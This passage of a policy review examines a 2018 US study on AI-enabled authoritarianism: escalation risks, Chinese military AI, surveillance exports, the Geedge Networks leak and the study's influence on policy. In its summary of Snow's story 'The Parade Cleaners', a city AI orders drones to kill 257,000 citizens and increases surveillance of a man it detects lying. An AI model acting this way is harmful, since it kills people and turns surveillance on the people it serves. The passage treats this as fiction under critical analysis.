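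The danger starts before any attack. Chinese leaders know that the target is tempting, so they search their networks for intruders and prepare to retaliate against the United States. American officials notice the preparations and try harder to get inside Chinese networks to see what is happening. But the access they need for spying would also help them switch the systems off. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, even if neither wants a fight. Wright compared it with the American military's dependence on satellites, which already makes the satellites a tempting target in a conflict with China.

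The scenario requires a state that depends heavily on its software. If someone had shut down Suzhou's credit scheme in 2018, residents would have lost only a few rewards. A government with a large staff of censors and police could go back to older methods for a while. The risk grows as the technology succeeds, because a state that replaces people with software has fewer people to call on when the software stops. Networks also fail without being attacked, and in a crisis leaders might have only hours to decide whether a failure was an act of war.

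### Machines in a crisis

Herbert Lin of Stanford University described four ways a conflict can escalate and gave an example of how AI could contribute to each.

| Escalation | How it happens | Lin's example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | One side intensifies the conflict because it expects to gain | Planning software that learned from situations unlike the actual war leads commanders to overestimate their strength |
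| Inadvertent | One side takes a step it considers modest, but the other side sees it as a serious escalation | A country attacks satellites that help its enemy find conventional missiles; the enemy also relies on them for warning of nuclear attack, and fears one is coming |
| Accidental | An operation has effects that its commanders did not intend | A weapon mistakes reflections of gunfire in a hospital's windows for shooting from inside, and destroys the hospital |
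| Catalytic | A third party provokes the other two | Someone plants fake recordings of each side's leaders where the other side's intelligence services will collect them |

Switching off Chongqing would be inadvertent escalation. Lin thought software would do little to prevent such mistakes, because its designers would have to assume what the opponent would tolerate, and the mistakes arise largely because people lack good information about that.

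His broader concern was that machine-learning systems often cannot detect when a situation is outside what they were trained to handle. A program trained to identify dog breeds may name a breed when shown a dolphin. A military system could make the same kind of error with an unfamiliar tactic, and its users might not notice. He cited a 2016 experiment in which people followed a robot's directions in a simulated emergency although they had just watched it navigate badly. Even when it pointed them towards a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave the way they had come in. Checking a system's advice also takes time, and armies often adopt such systems to save time. Martin Libicki of the US Naval Academy expected opponents to exploit these weaknesses, for example by laying out aluminium foil to stop robots that had learned to avoid the glint of water.

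Elsa Kania of Harvard found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had a particular reason to want help with command, because its leaders complained that some officers could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make sound operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. After the AI program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the PLA held high-level seminars on AI and command. One Chinese defence academic predicted that combat would become too fast for the human brain and that people would have to leave much of the decision-making to machines. Some units had been trying out a new command system since 2015, and a project to give nuclear submarine commanders an AI adviser was reportedly under way.

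Kania thought there was too little evidence to say that the PLA would remove people from such decisions entirely, and senior Chinese officers also wrote that people and machines would do best together. But PLA commanders tended to distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypassed the chain of command to direct lower units themselves, which she thought could lead them to rely on machines instead. Lin's argument makes that prospect more worrying, because officers who struggle to judge a situation have the most to gain from a program's advice but are the least likely to notice when it is wrong. AlphaGo is also a poor guide here because Go players can see the whole board and cannot deceive each other about what is on it.

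Lora Saalman of the EastWest Institute surveyed more than 300 Chinese papers and articles on hypersonic glide vehicles, which are very fast, manoeuvrable weapons that can evade missile defences. She saw a shift from countering such weapons towards building them with neural networks in their control systems. Samuel Bendett of CNA, a US research organisation, judged that Russia was still well behind China and the United States in AI, but that its military was investing heavily in the people and laboratories it would need.

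### Fiction from inside the system

In "Infinite Bio-Intelligence in the World of Sparrows", by Eleonore Pauwels and Sarah Denton, the narrator hunts for people whom the state considers a genetic burden. Her drone, Sparrow, recognises faces and sequences DNA from stray hair and skin. Delivering enough profiles will raise her own score and give her access to state fertility services. She addresses her thoughts to Liam, someone she loves, until Sparrow identifies him as the next target because of his diabetes, signs of depression and high risk of Alzheimer's disease. The match is 96% certain, and she sends in his file without questioning it, then daydreams about the clinic that will help her choose a healthy embryo. Then Sparrow asks whether the next face on the screen is hers. Pauwels and Denton ask what happens to loyalty between people when the state can monitor their biology as easily as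 their messages.

Lydia Kostopoulos wrote two imaginary government memos. The first follows a 2024 presidential election in which candidates campaigned in virtual and augmented reality (computer images laid over the real world), and creates a branch of American intelligence to collect information there. In the second, from 2029, the defence secretary addresses the risk that an enemy could extract secrets through devices that connect soldiers' brains to drones and other machines. She wanted officials to consider whether to spy on new social spaces and how to protect secrets once devices could access the brain.

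The first memo's timing was too early. In 2024 Meta was still presenting a prototype of its augmented-reality glasses, according to Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a Canadian government foresight office. The second memo's timing looks early too, because Policy Horizons Canada also reports that 15–30% of users cannot control a brain-computer interface accurately. Cruder brain monitoring already existed when Kostopoulos was writing. In 2018, Policy Horizons Canada notes, some Chinese soldiers and factory workers wore government-sponsored headgear that tracked their brain waves for fatigue and sudden changes of emotion.

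"The Parade Cleaners", by Lieutenant Colonel Jennifer Snow, takes place in a city where everyone has a coloured social rank that others can see. Chad, a security worker, watches the crowd at a festival. The authorities give every citizen a small drone as a present and promote many people from the lowest permitted rank, Red, to Green. That evening Chad finds armed drones killing the new Greens while trucks burn the bodies. The city's AI has calculated that 257,000 people must die to leave enough resources for more useful citizens. Several of his colleagues who objected are dead. Chad tells his superior that there is no problem, goes home and tells his wife that everything is fine. The AI detects that he is lying and orders more surveillance. Snow wanted readers to consider whether the programmers, the government or the public decide who benefits from such a system.

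Snow's story fits the study poorly as a forecast. Wright argued that prediction would let a state leave most people alone to work and spend, whereas the government in the story kills a quarter of a million people in an evening. But the stories do show the people who operate the system, who are mostly missing from the analytical chapters. Chad and the narrator of "Sparrows" both work for it and hope for promotion, and it watches them as closely as anyone. Chad's last scene also complicates Wright's idea that people who act loyal may come to believe in the role. If software can tell acting from belief, obedience no longer protects anyone, so people have less reason to keep up the act.

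Part VI ends with two essays about problems closer to home. Natasha Bajema of the National Defense University thought films about killer robots and superintelligent machines distracted people from the "data monster", her name for the combination of the internet, digitised records and algorithms that was already wearing away truth, privacy and freedom. One of her examples was an Amazon hiring program that was trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked women down.

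Regina Joseph, who founded a forecasting consultancy, thought China and Silicon Valley were both building systems of control. In her view, the Chinese state imposed its system, as in George Orwell's *1984*, while Americans willingly adopted theirs because the products were addictive, as Aldous Huxley had feared. Her comparison is a useful check on Wright's optimism about democracies, although it leaves out the difference between a company that wants to sell things and a state that can imprison people.

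Both essays also repeated the popular picture of social credit that Shazeda Ahmed corrected in the same book. Bajema described a trustworthiness score for citizens, and Joseph expected the system to be mandatory for everyone by 2020.

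## Surveillance exports and the study's influence on US policy, 2019 to 2026

The most important claim for American policymakers was that other governments were copying China and Russia. If so, the contest Wright described between types of government had already begun. Part III of the book by Ahmed and colleagues sets out the evidence as of 2018.

### Chinese equipment and Russian law

Valentin Weber of Oxford described three channels through which China exported its methods of controlling information. First, state agencies gave training and advice. For example, the Chinese military's intelligence division taught Sri Lankan officials to filter websites, and the Ministry of Public Security helped Cambodian police install cameras in Phnom Penh. Second, state-owned companies sold whole security systems. The China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation had a $1.2 billion contract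 in Venezuela for a monitoring system that included 30,000 new cameras. Third, private companies such as Huawei and ZTE sold filtering and surveillance equipment, and had expanded into "safe city" camera projects in more than 100 cities.

Weber thought the private companies were the most eager to open new markets, because they wanted profits. The state and its own companies also wanted to promote the Chinese way of handling information. He thought buyers were receptive because China had shown that a country could censor the internet and still grow quickly, and because they had watched protesters organise online in Iran in 2009 and during the Arab Spring. Laura Steckman of the MITRE Corporation, a US research contractor, added that China was seeking AI partnerships abroad, which could give it access to other countries' data and influence over technical standards.

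Russia offered a cheaper alternative to China's system. Robert Morgus of New America, a Washington think tank, wrote that China increasingly relied on code to enforce its controls while Russia relied on law. A government that wants to copy Russia needs broad speech laws, compliant internet providers, and interception equipment like SORM. This suited former Soviet states, which had inherited similar legal systems, and at least nine had copied parts of Russia's approach to electronic surveillance. Protei, a Russian maker of such equipment, listed more than 300 customers in 26 countries, including some in the Middle East and Latin America. But Morgus judged that Russian companies had sold little of this technology outside Belarus and Central Asia. Russia had more success in diplomacy. From 2011, it and its allies promoted a code of conduct at the United Nations that would support governments'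 claims to control information within their borders.

Buyers could also mix the two. Weber noted that Chinese companies were updating old SORM equipment in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

Morgus admitted that nobody knew whether the suppliers or the buyers were driving surveillance exports. The answer matters for policy. The United States can do a lot by obstructing Chinese companies if China is pushing its system on reluctant governments, but if the buyers want surveillance anyway, many of them will find another seller.

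### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and news reports for international sales of surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. They found 1,636 deals, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. The averages below cover the 100 largest economies.

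| Buyers | Deals with China | Deals with the US | Deals with all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| 48 mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much in total as the less democratic group, probably in part because they are richer. China stands out because it sold more to the less democratic group. But it made only about a quarter of the sales to that group, so a government that could not buy from China could have bought elsewhere. These figures are counts of deals, and the economists knew the value of only about 5% of them.

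Some countries trade more with China overall, so the economists compared its exports of surveillance AI with its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics. Only the AI exports went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. American exports of surveillance AI did not show this pattern.

The timing of purchases is better evidence of motives. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the less democratic countries were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in the same year. The estimate is imprecise, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. But Beraja and colleagues found no such rise for American AI, for Chinese sales to mature democracies, or in the years just before the unrest. Governments also tended to buy Chinese weapons at the same times.

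Governments worried about unrest seem to have driven these sales. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, and Chinese investment in infrastructure did not rise with unrest. But the economists could not test whether Beijing subsidised the sales, so Chinese promotion may still explain why these governments chose Chinese suppliers.

It is harder to say whether the purchases made countries less free. Elections also got worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during unrest, but the economists thought a government's decision to tighten control could cause both the purchases and the decline. Purchases of American AI were associated with a similar but less certain decline. Of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought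 less. With so few cases, chance could easily produce that gap.

### The Geedge leak

Weber's examples of Chinese advice abroad included Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, whom China had sent to Russia to share its practices. In September 2025 hacktivists published about 600 gigabytes of internal documents from Geedge Networks, which Fang co-founded, and from a state laboratory that works with it. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*, earlier evidence that China was exporting its model had been circumstantial or uncertain.

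The research group InterSecLab found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify. Geedge's main product is a device that telecoms operators install on their networks to inspect internet traffic. Officials can use it to see which sites and apps people are using, find VPN users, and block or slow connections.

Local officials decide what to block, according to *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025). Geedge pools the addresses of VPN servers from all its customers, so once one country identifies a server, the others can block it almost immediately. Customers can also receive features Geedge first tested in China. They give up some control in return. Geedge staff in China manage the systems remotely, and the company has shared data about its customers' internet users with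 students at the state laboratory, according to *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025).

It is less clear who is behind the exports. Fang said in January 2024 that the company wanted to promote Chinese solutions worldwide, especially in countries that had joined the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. But Tong and Cai found no explicit state orders in the leak, even though Geedge and the laboratory appear to have developed core software together. Weber's division between state and private channels is hard to apply to a private company that sells the products of state research.

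Pakistan is a good test of what drives adoption, because it was building a national firewall before it turned to Geedge. Amnesty International found that Pakistan installed the first version in 2018 with technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. The newer version combines Geedge technology with equipment from the American company Niagara Networks and software from a unit of France's Thales, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. Niagara said it follows US export rules and does not know who the end users are. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the country's wider surveillance and censorship system to companies in Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, China, Canada and the United States.

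The study was right that Chinese methods were spreading, and the leak is much stronger evidence of this than Weber had in 2018. But most of the governments concerned seem to have wanted control already, and China made it easier to get. The leak mainly concerns inspecting and blocking traffic, which does not depend on the advances in AI that Wright described, so it is poor evidence that other countries are adopting the predictive system at the centre of his argument.

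### The study's advice

The book's introduction recommends a strategy in three parts:

- Keep American democracy robust as it adopts the new technology. The dangers at home include capture by a few technology companies and a drift towards a surveillance state.
- Compete for influence in swing states and over international rules, together with allies and by diplomatic, economic, informational and commercial means.
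- Push back against China and Russia themselves, but in ways that limit the risk of spiralling fear and animosity.

Some contributors were more specific. Weber suggested sanctioning Chinese companies whose products had been tied to human rights abuses, and funding internet infrastructure that China did not build. Morgus wanted the United States to limit American and allied companies' sales of surveillance tools to authoritarian governments. The Pakistani case supports his proposal, since sanctions on Chinese companies alone would have left much of that system's supply chain unaffected.

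Morgus also wanted the Pentagon to help undecided countries with cybersecurity, because he thought that feeling insecure was part of what led governments to adopt digital authoritarianism. According to the trade figures, the governments bought surveillance AI when their own people were protesting. This fits his explanation, but better protection against hackers would not address domestic unrest.

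The parts of the strategy can also conflict. Sanctions on Chinese companies may help in swing states but also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to bring them down, the fear behind Wright's Chongqing scenario. He recognised the danger, but the strategy includes no way for officials to judge how much pressure is too much.

### Who took up the study

The study's best-documented audience is the office that commissioned it, Strategic Multi-Layer Assessment (SMA). SMA hosted Wright in 2018 and held a panel on 12 February 2019 at which Ahmed and five other contributors presented their work. In November 2020 it held another panel, with Britain's Ministry of Defence, on how democracies could compete with China's "digital authoritarianism" after the pandemic. Wright was to open the discussion, and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was to speak about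 "global swing states", according to SMA's *Artificial Intelligence, COVID, and Global Democratic-authoritarian Competition* (2020). By then, Air University Press had published the book in its relaunched Fairchild Series, which brought it to Air Force officers and students.

The clearest sign that the study's ideas lasted is *The future character of information in strategy* (Wright, 2021), a report that SMA sponsored for Air Force headquarters. The report listed the 2018 study as a companion work and returned to the danger in the Chongqing scenario that American officials would fail to understand how Chinese leaders saw such threats. It also kept the study's concern for democracy at home, stating that any defence against foreign information campaigns had to be compatible with democratic values.

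SMA also kept consulting the study's contributors. Morgus, Weber and Martin Libicki were among the 28 experts consulted for *The Character of Global Competition and Conflict, 2019-2029* (Astorino-Courtois, 2019). Military planners thus had repeated chances to hear the argument, and the Pentagon was willing to pay for more of it. But this is weak evidence that the study changed anyone's plans, because the same office sponsored most of this work and Wright usually presented it.

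Influence outside the Pentagon is harder to establish. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on China's digital authoritarianism in 2019, the Democratic minority on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee issued a report on the subject in 2020, and the National Security Commission on AI warned about authoritarian uses of the technology in 2021. The shared subject does not show that the study influenced them, because the idea was already popular. Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedoms, used the term "digital authoritarianism" in 2018. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, quotes an account from that year which found talk of a new cold war over AI throughout the American media by midsummer, about when Wright's essay came out. A citation would show that someone had read the study, but showing that it changed a decision would require something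 like a draft or an official's own account.

Policies that resemble the study's advice are even weaker evidence of its influence. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put several Chinese surveillance companies on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang, much as Weber had suggested. But the abuses were already well known and gave the department enough reason to act without the study.

More recent American policy has followed some of the study's advice and neglected other parts. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 called for exporting complete packages of American AI to allies and partners, and for resisting Chinese companies' efforts to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Both are close to the study's advice on swing states and international rules. Washington also pushes back on China directly by restricting exports of advanced chips, though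 He and Heeks attribute those controls to fears about China's hacking and military power rather than its methods of government. The advice to guard against technology companies and surveillance at home has faded most, and it fits badly with a plan whose main aim is to win a race by removing obstacles to AI development.

### Objections to a world of two blocs

A review by He and Heeks covers 62 academic publications that discuss an "AI cold war", along with major policy documents. The critics it describes think the phrase exaggerates Chinese capabilities, much as Americans once imagined a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. They suspect that technology and defence companies like the phrase because it attracts contracts and discourages regulation. They also expect it to encourage an arms race and make cooperation on research and safety rules harder. And they object that a picture of two blocs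 leaves out everyone else, including developing countries with their own reasons for wanting AI.

The complaint about exaggeration now looks weak, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The point about other countries looks much stronger, because these buyers did not have to join a bloc. Pakistan's firewall combined Chinese, American and French technology, and Kazakhstan has used both Russian-style interception systems and Chinese censorship equipment. China's exports of surveillance AI were split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries.

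Wright had anticipated some of this. He described three models of government rather than two, and called his map of great powers and swing states "deliberately simplified". He expected swing states to differ greatly from one another, and their rulers and citizens to disagree about which model they preferred. He also thought a model's appeal would be only one influence, along with military power, economic interest, old grievances and luck. He doubted that "ideology" was the right word for what China offered, because the Communist Party had dropped most of its communism and had little left but nationalism.

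These cautions count against the charge that he saw the world as two armed camps. They count less against the complaint about other countries, because the term "swing state" still describes a country by which great power it might lean towards. A government facing protests may care very little about that. It wants equipment that works, and may buy some from each side.
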